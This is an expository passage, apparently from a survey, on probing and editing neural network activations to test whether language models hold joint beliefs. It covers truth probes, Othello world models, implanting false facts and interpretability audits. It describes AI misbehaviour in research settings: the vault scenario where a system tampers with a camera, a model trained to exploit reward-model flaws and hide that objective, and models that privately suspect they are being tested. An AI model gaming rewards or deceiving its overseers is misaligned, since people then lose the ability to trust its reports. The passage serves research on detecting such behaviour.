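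To decode a quantity instead of a yes or no, researchers use the weighted sum itself as the estimate. They usually score the result by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the quantity that the probe accounts for. A score of 1 means the probe's estimates are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than always guessing the average.

A probe with thousands of weights can fit a small dataset by luck, so researchers score it on examples they didn't use to fit it. They may also refit the probe on shuffled labels, which should bring its score down to chance.

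Even then, the probe may be doing the inference that we want to credit to the network. The activations come from the text, so much of the information was already there before the network processed it. Sobotka and colleagues, whose probes recovered hidden facts from models playing games, checked for this by fitting the same kind of probe to the raw facts in the prompt. This second probe came close to the original only at estimating how often an opponent chose each move, which takes little more than counting. It was near chance at identifying the opponent's type, so the network must have done some of that inference itself.

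Another check is to probe a network before training. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reports an $R^2$ of at least 0.83 for an untrained transformer, which rose to at least 0.998 with training. An untrained network scrambles information about recent tokens but doesn't necessarily lose it, so a probe can score well if those tokens mostly determine the answer. The evidence of learning in that experiment is the rise from 0.83, since the network reached that score without training.

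### What a decoded belief has to do

Chalmers calls the broader aim propositional interpretability, which means explaining a system's mechanisms in terms of its attitudes to propositions, such as the belief that a bridge is large or the goal of winning a game. Finding which concepts are active in a network is not enough, because "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether the network represents an instruction to kill humans or a ban on killing them.

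Chalmers's long-term goal is "thought logging", a running list of a system's main attitudes. During a chess game, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgment with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move wins, and then the goal of making that move. Probes are only a limited start towards this, because each one needs its own training and a set of cases where researchers know the truth, so probes won't find a belief that nobody thought to look for. In 2024, Feng and colleagues partly overcame this limit by combining one probe for names, one for countries and one for which name goes with which country. They could then read off propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy".

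Even a complete log of a system's attitudes would only list them, and the entries might have separate sources. Chalmers also suggests logging the reasons that connect one attitude to another and the mechanism behind each, which would be closer to what we need to show joint belief.

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for a belief-like representation, each of which a network can meet to some degree:

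- Accuracy: the decoded beliefs are mostly true where the model ought to know the answer.
- Coherence: they roughly obey logic and probability, survive rewording, and extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
- Uniformity: the same decoding method works for different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on the representation to produce its output.

Coherence bears most directly on joint belief, since a state that fixes many answers together should make them consistent. Use is needed to establish claim (c), that the encoded model produces the answers. Accuracy is little evidence of joint belief, because separate true beliefs also agree with one another. Uniformity is easy to overrate, because a network could mark truth with one direction for every subject and still reach each verdict separately, much as a teacher can mark unrelated essays on the same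 scale.

We also have to check whether the coherence comes from the network or from the probe. Sobotka and colleagues' poker probes gave a probability for each card an opponent might hold, but their last step scaled those probabilities to add up to 1, so the total would have been 1 whatever the network contained.

### The search for a truth direction

In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements from false ones on subjects including animals, cities, companies and chemical elements. They tested each probe on a subject left out of its training, with fairly good results. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the method for a model with 33 billion weights and also tested the probes on negated versions of the statements, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

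| Statements tested | No negations in training | Some negations in training |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% correct | not tested |
| Negated scientific facts | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | not tested |
| Negated company statements | 43–56% | 57–63% |

The ranges cover three layers of the network. About half the negated statements were true, so guessing would have scored 50%. A probe that ignored the word "not" would have been right about 18% of the time on the negated facts. The actual probes did better than that but worse than guessing, so they had learned something that correlated with truth in plain statements but often gave the wrong answer on negated ones.

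Burns and colleagues had tried to do without labels altogether. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), they trained a probe on pairs made of a statement $x^+$ and its negation $x^-$, and asked only that its two outputs behave like opposites. For each pair, training reduces

$$\left(1 - p(x^+) - p(x^-)\right)^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalises probabilities near 0.5, since otherwise the probe could satisfy the first term by answering 0.5 to everything. Burns and colleagues reported accuracy above 80% on many datasets, and the probes were slightly more accurate than the models' own answers.

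But a probe can reach a perfect score by giving 1 to every statement without a "not" and 0 to the rest. Burns and colleagues had adjusted the activations to prevent this, but the adjustment didn't work when Levinstein and Herrmann applied the method to simple sentences. At the last layer, their probe averaged 0.97 on plain statements and 0.04 on negated ones, and its accuracy was 55%.

Better data might fix that particular failure. Levinstein and Herrmann's deeper objection is that many properties besides truth satisfy the same condition. For example, the probability that a statement is true and widely believed, plus the probability that it is false or not widely believed, also equals 1. Adding the other laws of probability would rule out some of these properties, but not all. The method also can't recover degrees of belief, because a probe that assigns 0.6 and 0.4 to a pair gets a higher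 penalty than one that assigns 0.99 and 0.01, whatever the network's own probabilities are.

Later work looked for structure that would explain the trouble with negation. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark found that the truth direction for affirmative statements about cities differed from the one for negated statements. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) described two directions. Along the first, true statements lie on one side and false ones on the other. Along the second, the sides swap for negated statements. This would explain why the early probes failed. Suppose a true affirmative statement has the coordinates (1, 1), a false affirmative statement (−1, −1), and a true negated statement (1, −1). A probe that adds the two coordinates separates the affirmative statements but gives 0 for every negated one. A probe that puts more weight on the second coordinate does worse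 than chance on negated statements, as Levinstein and Herrmann's probes did.

Context is also a problem for probes. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, put supporting, contradicting or irrelevant sentences before a statement and measured how a probe's output for that statement changed. The output responded to relevant context, but often also to context that should have made no difference.

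Conjunctions give a sharper test of coherence. If a probe decodes 0.8 for A and 0.7 for B, a coherent probability for "A and B" must lie between 0.5 and 0.7. Passing this test would not establish joint belief, because the network can judge both halves when it reads "A and B". In all these experiments, the researchers read the activations after the network had read the statement, which is in effect the question, so a truth probe can't show that one state fixed the answers before the network read the question.

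### A state that covers everything to come

The clearest candidate for a joint representation comes from small networks trained on artificial sequences, where the probe reads the network's activations before the "questions" arrive. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) used sequences from hidden Markov models, which are machines with a few hidden states. At each step, the machine produces a symbol and moves to a state, with probabilities that depend only on the state it was in.

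A simple machine produces a 0, then a 1, then a random digit (0 or 1 with equal probability), and repeats this cycle. An observer who sees only the digits has to work out where in the cycle the machine is. At the start, each of the three positions has probability 1/3. If the first digit is a 1, it came from either the "1" step (probability 1/3) or the random step (1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6). The observer therefore gives probability 2/3 to the random step coming next and 1/3 to the "0" step. If the next digit is a 0, it came from either the random step (2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3) or the "0" step (1/3). These are equally likely, so the observer now gives probability 1/2 to the "0" step coming next and 1/2 to the "1" step.

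In general, if $\eta_i$ is the probability of hidden state $i$, and $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ is the chance that a machine in state $i$ produces symbol $x$ and moves to state $j$, then after seeing $x$ the new probability of state $j$ is

$$\eta'_j = \frac{\sum_i \eta_i\, T^{(x)}_{ij}}{\sum_{i,k} \eta_i\, T^{(x)}_{ik}}.$$

This is Bayes' rule applied to a machine that changes state as we observe it. Shai and colleagues call the list of probabilities $\eta$ a belief state.

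| Digits seen | Belief: about to produce 0 / 1 / random | Chance the next digit is 0 | Chance the one after is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

The three belief states give the same probability for the next digit but disagree about the one after it. A belief state also covers combinations. The probability that the next two symbols are $x$ and then $y$ is

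$$\sum_{i,j,k} \eta_i\, T^{(x)}_{ij}\, T^{(y)}_{jk},$$

and longer sequences just add more factors. Three numbers therefore give a joint distribution over everything the machine might produce from then on, including the answer to a question such as "will the next two digits match?"

The main experiment used Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three symbols. In the version that Riechers and colleagues later used, the machine stays in the same state 90% of the time, and each state produces its own symbol 85% of the time. After the symbols a, a, b, an ideal observer would give the three states probabilities of about 54%, 42% and 4%. If we plot every belief the observer can reach as a point in a triangle, with a corner for each state, the points form a fractal.

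Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next symbol. Then they looked for a single linear map

$$b \approx Wa + c$$

from its 64 activations at the last layer to the ideal observer's belief $b$. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal. It took shape gradually during training and appeared again when the researchers fitted the map to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief went with which sequence, every point collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the map wasn't simply drawing the picture they wanted.

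Experiments on Mess3 can't show that the network represents anything beyond its next prediction. Each belief gives different probabilities for the next symbol, so a probe that seems to read the belief might be reading the prediction instead. The researchers therefore turned to a process that produces two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An ideal observer of this process has 36 possible belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit.

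The network distinguished between beliefs even when they gave the same next-bit prediction. Distances between the belief states decoded from its activations closely matched the true distances between beliefs ($R^2$ = 0.95), but matched the distances between next-bit predictions much less well (0.31). At each step the network only has to predict the next bit, so a system that worked out each answer separately would not need to represent these differences yet.

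This is the best evidence so far in this reference for claim (b), that a joint model is encoded inside. Oddly, no single layer of the network represented these beliefs well, and the pattern appeared only when the researchers combined the activations from all the layers. So "one internal state" here has to mean everything the network computes at that token.

The result wasn't inevitable either. A network that passes forward only a summary of the past has to keep such distinctions to predict well later, but a transformer can access the earlier symbols at every step. One hand-built transformer solves the three-bit task without representing its beliefs linearly. However, Shai and colleagues did not test how the network updated its beliefs, and their machines had at most five hidden states. For a board game or ordinary language, the full list of probabilities would be too long to fit in the activations,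 so a network would have to compress it.

### Telling one hidden model from another

Infinitely many hidden models can produce sequences with exactly the same probabilities. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, asked which kind of model a trained network's activations resemble. They chose some sequences that an ordinary hidden Markov model can produce only with infinitely many states, although a much more compact description exists. For one process, the compact description uses the mathematics of a quantum bit, and a belief is a point in a disc instead of a triangle. Another process requires an even more general theory. The network's activations are continuous numbers, which can represent a point in a disc as easily as a point in a triangle, without anything quantum happening inside the network.

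The researchers trained several types of network on the sequences and compared the angles between belief states with the angles decoded from the activations. The decoded angles matched the compact model almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 0.99 or more for every process shown. For a rival model, the $R^2$ was 0.42 to 0.56 for the quantum process and 0.36 for the other process. Untrained networks fitted the compact model poorly.

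The rival model in this comparison was an approximation that looked only at the last three symbols, so it made different predictions and behaviour could have ruled it out. The comparison therefore doesn't show that probing can choose between models that no questioner could tell apart. According to Riechers and colleagues' theory, the smallest models that make exactly the same predictions are all linear transformations of one another, so if a linear probe can decode beliefs in one, another can decode beliefs in the rest equally well. Linear probes therefore give no reason to prefer one of these models, which are like different sets of labels for the same states.

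Activations could reveal more than questioning when one model is larger than it needs to be. If the number machine counts to 11 instead of 5, a probe might distinguish its states for 2 and 8, although no question could.

A network's activations may also show whether it stores its beliefs jointly or separately. *Beliefs in feedback* studied sequences from interacting processes and found that its trained transformers kept a separate belief about each process. For two processes with three states each, storing the two beliefs separately takes four numbers, while a full joint distribution over the nine combinations takes eight. Separate storage loses information only if the hidden states are related given what the network has seen, because it leaves out the relationship that a joint distribution would include.

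### From toy networks to language models

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, looked for belief states in six open language models that had not been trained on this task. They gave each language model 20,000 symbols from a hidden Markov model, written as letters such as "F Q V F Q", from which it had to infer the pattern. They designed 30 of the 40 hidden Markov models for the study, so those were unlikely to be in the training data.

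The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 symbols and then levelled off. Linear probes fitted to the models' activations on the last 5,000 symbols recovered the ideal observer's beliefs with a best $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the machine. $R^2$ was very low for shuffled and random beliefs.

Even sequences in which each symbol depended at most on the one before it produced surprisingly high scores for most types of machine. A more informative comparison is with the score a probe could get from the correct next-symbol probabilities alone. For two of the four families of machines, the activations carried belief information beyond those probabilities. For a third, the result varied with the settings. Mess3 showed no extra information, as expected, because its beliefs and predictions are interchangeable. When the researchers changed the decoded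 belief, the models' next predictions moved towards the new belief. The most important question for joint belief, whether the extra information affects any prediction after the next one, is unresolved.

Learning an artificial code from 20,000 symbols is also very different from holding beliefs about France. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) argues that success with synthetic sequences doesn't show that networks track belief states in ordinary language, and proposes testing this by hiding a known variable in realistic text.

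Searching directly for belief-shaped patterns can turn up patterns that don't represent beliefs. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes one way this can happen, called "tiling", in which several features of a network each cover part of a range. For example, three features for cold, mild and hot weather could form a triangle like the one for Mess3, even though no point inside it means "probably hot, possibly mild". One warning sign is that the best single feature predicts as well as the whole group.

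### Decoded beliefs, stated beliefs and moves

In one of Sobotka and colleagues' games, a model and an opponent each choose A or B for up to 30 rounds. The prompt gives the payoffs but not the opponent's tendency to play A or B, so the model has to infer it. The researchers probed the model's activations just before it chose a move, and separately asked the model to state the opponent's probabilities.

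Llama 3.1 70B played much worse than its decoded beliefs allowed. If it had played the best reply to its decoded belief, it would have gained 96% of the improvement available to a player who knew the opponent's true tendency. Its actual play achieved only 34% of the improvement from random to perfect play.

The model's preference for the letter A was part of the problem. When A was the best move, the model often gave it a probability above 90%, but when B was best, it gave B a much lower probability. Its moves were also worse than its stated beliefs warranted, so the problem wasn't only in putting beliefs into words. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed the moves a lot but didn't reliably raise the payoff. In the newer GPT-5.4 mini, whose activations outsiders can't read, the gap between stated beliefs and moves largely closed with two possible moves but returned with three.

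In another test, the model had to work out which of two types of opponent it faced. Probes for the larger models were right more than 75% of the time when the prompt described each type's tendencies. When the model had to derive those tendencies from each type's payoffs, accuracy sometimes fell almost to chance. But the larger models chose the best reply more often in this harder version than in the easier one, so something other than the opponent's type as the probe decoded it probably guided their moves.

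The probes were more accurate than the models' own statements, but the researchers had trained the probes on thousands of games with known answers, while the models had to answer without that help. Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they are not what he believes. A probe can similarly correct a network's systematic errors and so be more accurate than any estimate the network itself uses. Sobotka and colleagues define an internal belief as the most accurate estimate a linear probe can recover, and don't assume that the model uses it. That definition is good for measuring how much information the model leaves unused, but weaker as an account of what the model believes.

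Using a separate probe for each hidden fact also gives little evidence about joint belief. In the poker game, each of three players gets a card from a deck of 20, so two opponents can't both hold the 20. Two probes, one for each opponent's card, might each give the 20 a probability of 0.3 without showing whether the network rules out both opponents holding it. A single probe for both cards wouldn't show this either, because it would learn from its own training games that the two cards always differ. A better test would use hidden facts whose relationship changes from game to game, so that the probe could get the relationship right only by reading it from the activations.

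### The reporter problem

In the artificial tasks, researchers can calculate the right answer and check a probe against it. They hope to use probes where nobody can calculate the answer. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu explained why that is difficult.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. People watch the vault through a camera, but a thief could steal the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the picture still looks normal. The system predicts the effects of its actions in great detail, so its internal state may well represent that the diamond is gone. To find out, people train a "reporter" that reads the activations and answers questions such as "is the diamond still there?", using cases where they are confident of the answer.

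Two different reporters would do equally well in training: one that translates what the system represents about the diamond, and one that predicts what a person looking at the camera picture would say. They agree on every training case because people judge those cases correctly, and they disagree only when the picture misleads people. Adding more examples of the same kind therefore won't distinguish them. The second reporter may also be easier to learn if the system already has a good model of what people think.

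A linear probe is too simple to simulate a person from scratch, but it may not need to, because language models learn from human writing and their activations probably contain a good deal of information about what people tend to believe. A probe trained on uncontroversial facts could detect that instead of truth, since in almost any list of statements that researchers can label with confidence, the true ones are also the ones most people believe.

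In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2024), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes on the middle layers usually recovered the right answer even when the model gave Bob's wrong one, so a probe can do more than predict the model's output. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew the right answers and had trained the models to give the wrong ones. The task would be much harder if everyone who labels the data shared the same mistake.

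Checking whether the decoded answers fit together wouldn't solve the problem, because the imagined person at the camera also has a fairly coherent view of the vault. If the picture shows the diamond in place, that person will say that it is there, that nobody has taken it and that the alarm had no reason to ring. A reporter that copied those answers would seem to have found a joint belief. The network might well encode such a belief, but it would be the network's model of what the person believes.

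## Changing the internal state, and what that can and cannot settle

A probe can recover a coherent set of beliefs from a network even when those beliefs don't produce the network's answers. To test claim (c), that the encoded model produces the answers, researchers have to change an encoded belief and see which answers change.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains the idea with an analogy. A bird outside your window keeps calling out moves for your game of Othello, and nearly all of them are legal. You go outside and find two kinds of seed laid out in a grid that matches your board. The grid seems to be the bird's record of the game, but it could be a by-product that the bird never looks at. To find out, you swap one seed for the other kind. If the next calls are legal on the altered grid but not on your board, the bird is using the seeds.

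### What one change should do to many answers

If a system holds its beliefs jointly, editing one belief should change every answer that depends on it, keep those answers consistent with one another, and leave the rest alone. Suppose a system gives distances and directions between towns, and we have used a probe to find what looks like a map in its activations. We then move Lyon 50 km east on that map.

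| What is inside the system | Distances from Lyon | Directions from Lyon |
|---|---|---|
| One map behind both kinds of answer | change | change to match |
| Two identical maps, and we edit the one used for distances | change | stay the same |
| A map that the system never uses | stay the same | stay the same |

An intervention can therefore separate these systems even if they gave identical answers before the edit.

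The edit has to be precise, because if the system has two copies of the map and we move Lyon on both at once, they will look like one map. Even a successful edit shows only that a state can control the answers. To learn whether the system normally relies on that state, we would have to remove the information and check whether the answers get worse.

### Editing an Othello board

The best-known test of this kind is in *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022). In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was only lists of squares, without the board or the rules. Its top prediction for the next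 move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. For a network trained without any of the games that began on one of the four possible opening squares, the rate was 0.02%, so it can't have simply memorised the games.

The researchers trained probes to read the contents of each square from the network's activations. The best probes were wrong on 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for similar probes on an untrained network. The researchers then adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, and had the network predict the next move.

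Changing one disc should alter several answers. Suppose it is Black's turn, and a row contains an empty square, a white disc, a black disc and another empty square. Black can trap the white disc by playing on the first square. If the black disc becomes white, that move no longer traps anything. If there is also an empty square above the changed disc and a black disc below it, Black can now trap the changed disc by playing above it. A network that uses its encoded board should drop the first move and add the second.

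For an edited board with ten legal moves, for example, Li and colleagues took the network's ten most probable moves and counted the illegal moves on that list and the legal ones missing from it. They did this for 1,000 boards that could occur in a legal game and 1,000 that couldn't. The average number of errors was 0.12 for the possible boards and 0.06 for the impossible ones. Without the edit, the averages would have been 2.68 and 2.59. Since every illegal move on the list takes the place of a legal one, errors come in pairs, so at most 6% of the possible boards and 3% of the impossible ones had any error. The impossible boards are especially good evidence, because the network can't have learned replies to positions that never occur.

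The probes were themselves small neural networks, so the probe rather than the network might have worked out the board, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed this doubt. Earlier linear probes, trained to classify discs as black or white, had failed, with an accuracy of about 75%. Nanda and colleagues instead trained linear probes to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, and accuracy rose to 99.6%. Recording the board this way makes sense because the network predicts moves for both players in turn.

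They could then edit the board with simple addition:

$$x' = x + \alpha d,$$

where $x$ is the list of activations at one layer, $d$ is the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on a particular square, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the push. Flipping a disc in this way left an average of 0.10 errors, and erasing one left 0.02. The direction for a given square is the same in every game, so the edit has little room to sneak in the right moves for a particular position.

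### One board or several

These results are strong evidence for claim (c), but they don't show that the network has a single representation of the board. Li and colleagues had to edit several layers. In one example, they flipped a disc at one layer and the next layer restored its original colour. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a “World Model”?* (2025) compares the network's activations to scratch paper, on which successive layers build up the board and use it.

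Nanda and colleagues shifted the activations at every layer in the same direction. This works well, but it changes every version of the board together, so it can't show whether changing one version would change the others. They also measured only the network's next move, not whether an edited disc would still affect the network ten moves later.

In 2024, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* reported that the network seems to work out the state of the board using many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board, rather than one general procedure. One such rule might be that if a player has just moved on a certain square and the next two squares are full, the nearer disc has changed colour. One reader replied that this may be close to the best method available to such a network. An eight-layer transformer can't update the board move by move through a 60-move game, because each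 update would need its own layer.

A board computed from many small rules can still be a joint-belief representation, just as a map that everyone uses can be drawn in parts by many surveyors. The rules would be evidence against joint belief only if they produced moves without using the board.

The network may find some legal moves without first working out the whole board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) gives the standard account, in which the network first updates its internal board and then uses it to find legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues found that from about halfway through the game, the network often gets all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than it gets the board right. This held even when they required only 90% of the board to be correct, or only the squares needed to make each move legal. Late in the game most empty squares are legal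 moves, so a shortcut may be enough. Yet edits to the internal board still worked in late positions, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without an edit. The network may use both routes, or its shortcuts may depend on the same information about individual squares.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the work with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They matched the models' internal features to the board without using labelled positions, with accuracy of up to 99%, and found that different models had learned similar features. They consider this much stronger evidence than earlier studies provided. The result makes it less likely that the board representation is a quirk of one small network or one probe, but it doesn't show whether the models use that representation.

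Similar features can also do different jobs. *MetaOthello* (2026) describes a way to check this in networks that have learned several versions of the game. The researchers take the direction for a square from one version and use it to edit the board in another. The same method could test whether a language model has fragmented beliefs, by finding the direction for a belief in a news quiz and seeing whether editing along it also changes the answers on a medical form.

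### A rhyme chosen in advance

Some of the clearest evidence that a language model can choose a word before writing it comes from poetry. In 2025, Anthropic researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its activations already represented "rabbit", and the line ended with that word. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a line that led up to "green". *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the model as representing a goal ahead of time and using it to shape the words in between.

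Here the model has made a commitment, and the intervention shows that several later words depend on it. The secret-number games produced no such commitment. But a rhyme leaves few options, and the plan has to last for only one line. The result shows that a network can hold an unwritten choice for a short time, not that it does so when a user asks it to think of a number.

### Implanting a fact and checking its consequences

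Researchers can change a fact in a model and check some of its consequences, though nobody can list everything that should follow from a belief about the real world. In an early test in 2023, Cohen and colleagues edited new facts into language models and asked about their implications. For example, if Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son, he is Lily-Rose Depp's brother. The editing methods did not update the related facts consistently. In the same year, Hase and colleagues found that the layer where a fact seemed to be stored did not predict which layer was best to edit, so a successful edit doesn't show where the network kept the fact.

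Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, ran a much broader test. They gave Llama 3.3 70B 24 false facts, one at a time, ranging from plausible news (Indonesia had withdrawn its application to join the BRICS group) to obvious falsehoods (gravity follows an inverse cube law). They compared three methods:

- a system prompt, chosen as the most effective of 20 written by another model;
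- AlphaEdit, which makes small, targeted changes to the weights;
- training on 40,000 model-written documents that treated the fact as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

One false fact was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety procedures in a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers.

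For most facts, prompting and document training both affected answers to related questions, sometimes ones several steps away from the fact itself. A model trained to believe a false law of gravity changed its estimate of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. AlphaEdit did badly, often implanting one consequence of a fact without the others.

Slocum and colleagues then challenged the beliefs. They told the model that it had been trained on something false and should reason from first principles, asked it to find errors in a text containing the false fact, and had another model argue against the fact for four turns. Document-trained models usually kept the belief unless it was absurd, while prompted models often gave it up. Letting a document-trained version of another model, Qwen3-32B, reason for up to 1,200 tokens made little difference.

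Implanting a single fact through document training changed many of the model's answers, but this does not establish joint belief, because the model could have learned many of those answers separately. The researchers wrote a detailed description of a world where the fact was true, with supporting evidence and possible consequences, and based the training documents on it. One way to find out would be to locate the implanted belief in the activations, reverse it there, and see whether the answers about ovens, safety and budgets all return to normal.

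AlphaEdit is closer to the Othello test because it targets specific weights. Its failure suggests that no single place it could edit controlled all the related answers, though it may instead have edited the wrong place. Another sign of fragmentation is that the gravity model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but called the law false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

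A follow-up, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), combined prompting with training. The researchers put facts in a marked section of the prompt and trained the model on 200 to 500 documents per fact, so that it would treat anything in that section as true. This worked better than prompting an ordinary model, but the belief still gave way when a user kept arguing against it. The belief held up better in models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

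### Investigators with and without internal access

If looking inside a network is valuable, investigators who can do it should outperform those who can only ask questions. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, compared the two approaches on a guessing game. They trained 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each to give hints about one secret word without saying it. The word appeared in neither the training conversations nor the prompt, so each model had to infer it from the hints it was trained on. Each model's word is the same in every game, so the weights can store it, unlike a number picked for one game.

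Two methods used the activations. The logit lens takes activations from an earlier layer and puts them through the network's last step, which turns activations into probabilities for the next token. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations down into features, many of which match recognisable concepts.

| Method | Looks inside? | Found the word in at least one of ten tries |
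|---|---|---|
| Ask for the word | no | 0% |
| Use cleverer prompts | no | 17.5% |
| Write the start of the model's answer ("My secret word is") before the game | no | 15% |
| Do the same after three turns of the game | no | 70% |
| Give the hints to another model and let it guess | no | 95% |
| Logit lens, one guess per try | yes | 35% |
| Logit lens, five guesses per try | yes | 75% |
| Sparse autoencoder, one guess per try | yes | 35% |
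| Sparse autoencoder, five guesses per try | yes | 55% |

The best method, guessing from the hints, did not examine the model's internal state. The 75% for the logit lens overstates how well it worked, because five guesses on each of ten tries allow up to 50 different words. Cywiński and colleagues point out that guessing from hints is unlikely to work as well on a model that actively hides a goal, since the hints in this game were meant to be informative.

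The methods also support different claims. When another model guesses "dance" from the hints, that shows that a word fits the answers, which is claim (a). Finding "dance" in a middle layer with the logit lens is evidence for (b). Neither result shows that the encoded word produces the hints. To show that, someone would have to replace the encoded word with another and see whether the hints change to match.

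Another 2025 experiment used a secret that was harder to find. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. For example, the system supposedly gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so the model added chocolate even where it didn't belong. Four teams that didn't know the objective had three days to find it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed.

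The successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, though their success is often credited to internal access. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), interpretability tools had helped investigators in this game by leading them back to informative training data. The comparison therefore shows that questioning alone wasn't enough for the unsuccessful team, but it doesn't show how much the activations contributed to the other teams' success.

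The game is also a good model of the problem of joint belief, because an investigator sees dozens of odd habits and has to find out whether a single motive explains them. Marks and colleagues found behavioural evidence consistent with a single motive: the model also exploited flaws it had read about but never practised exploiting, as we would expect if it had one.

### Turning activations into text

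Anthropic's natural language autoencoders describe a model's activations in ordinary English. Researchers make two modified copies of the model. One, $V$, turns a list of activations $a$ into a short text, and the other, $R$, produces an estimate of the activations from the text alone. They train the copies to make $R(V(a))$ as close as possible to $a$. A text that captures more of the information in the activations should allow a better reconstruction.

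Anthropic gave the tool to automated investigators in a new version of the hidden-objective game, in which they had no access to the training data. The investigators found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with the tool and in less than 3% without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. Looking inside the model clearly helped, but they still usually failed.

The tool also produced descriptions suggesting that Claude suspected a test in 26% of problems from a well-known coding benchmark and in less than 1% of real conversations from users who had agreed to share their data. The figure was 16% in another test, which checked whether Claude would do something destructive while coding, although Claude never mentioned a test in its replies.

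These figures may overstate or understate what the model believed. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) notes that training rewards explanations for allowing a good reconstruction, but doesn't directly reward them for being faithful. The copy that writes the explanations is a language model and may add its own guesses. If the activations contain details of an artificial-looking scenario, it might write that this "feels like" a test even if the original model hadn't concluded that. This is a version of the reporter problem. Anthropic found that the explanations sometimes included details that weren't in the conversation, such as a phrase about wearing a white jacket. Researchers can catch these mistakes by checking the conversation, but they have no such record of the model's beliefs.

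In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) announced that Anthropic's interpretability team would concentrate more on work with near-term safety uses. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their visible reasoning is a poorer guide. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy tools that inspect activations directly. By May 2026, Anthropic had used the autoencoders in safety audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, but its researchers read the descriptions for general themes and didn't rely on single claims. They also found that running the tool on every token of a long conversation took too much compute.

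### Asking a model about a planted thought

Self-reports are hard to check because we usually don't know what was in the model to report. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey got around this by recording the activations that went with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and adding them to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation. Lindsey then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought and, if so, what it was about.

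The best models tested, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, correctly detected and named the planted concept about 20% of the time when Lindsey used the best layer and strength. They rarely reported a concept when none had been planted, so a correct report is much stronger evidence than a failure to report. If false alarms happened 2% of the time, for example, a correct report would multiply the odds that a concept had been planted by ten, while a failure to report would reduce those odds by only about 18%.

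Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to the secret-choice games. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called it an accident. But when Lindsey also planted the concept of bread in the activations from before the word appeared, the model more often said it had meant the word, and gave a reason. So these reports depended partly on earlier internal activity, not just on the visible text. It was also easy to make the reports false, since the model hadn't chosen the word in either case.

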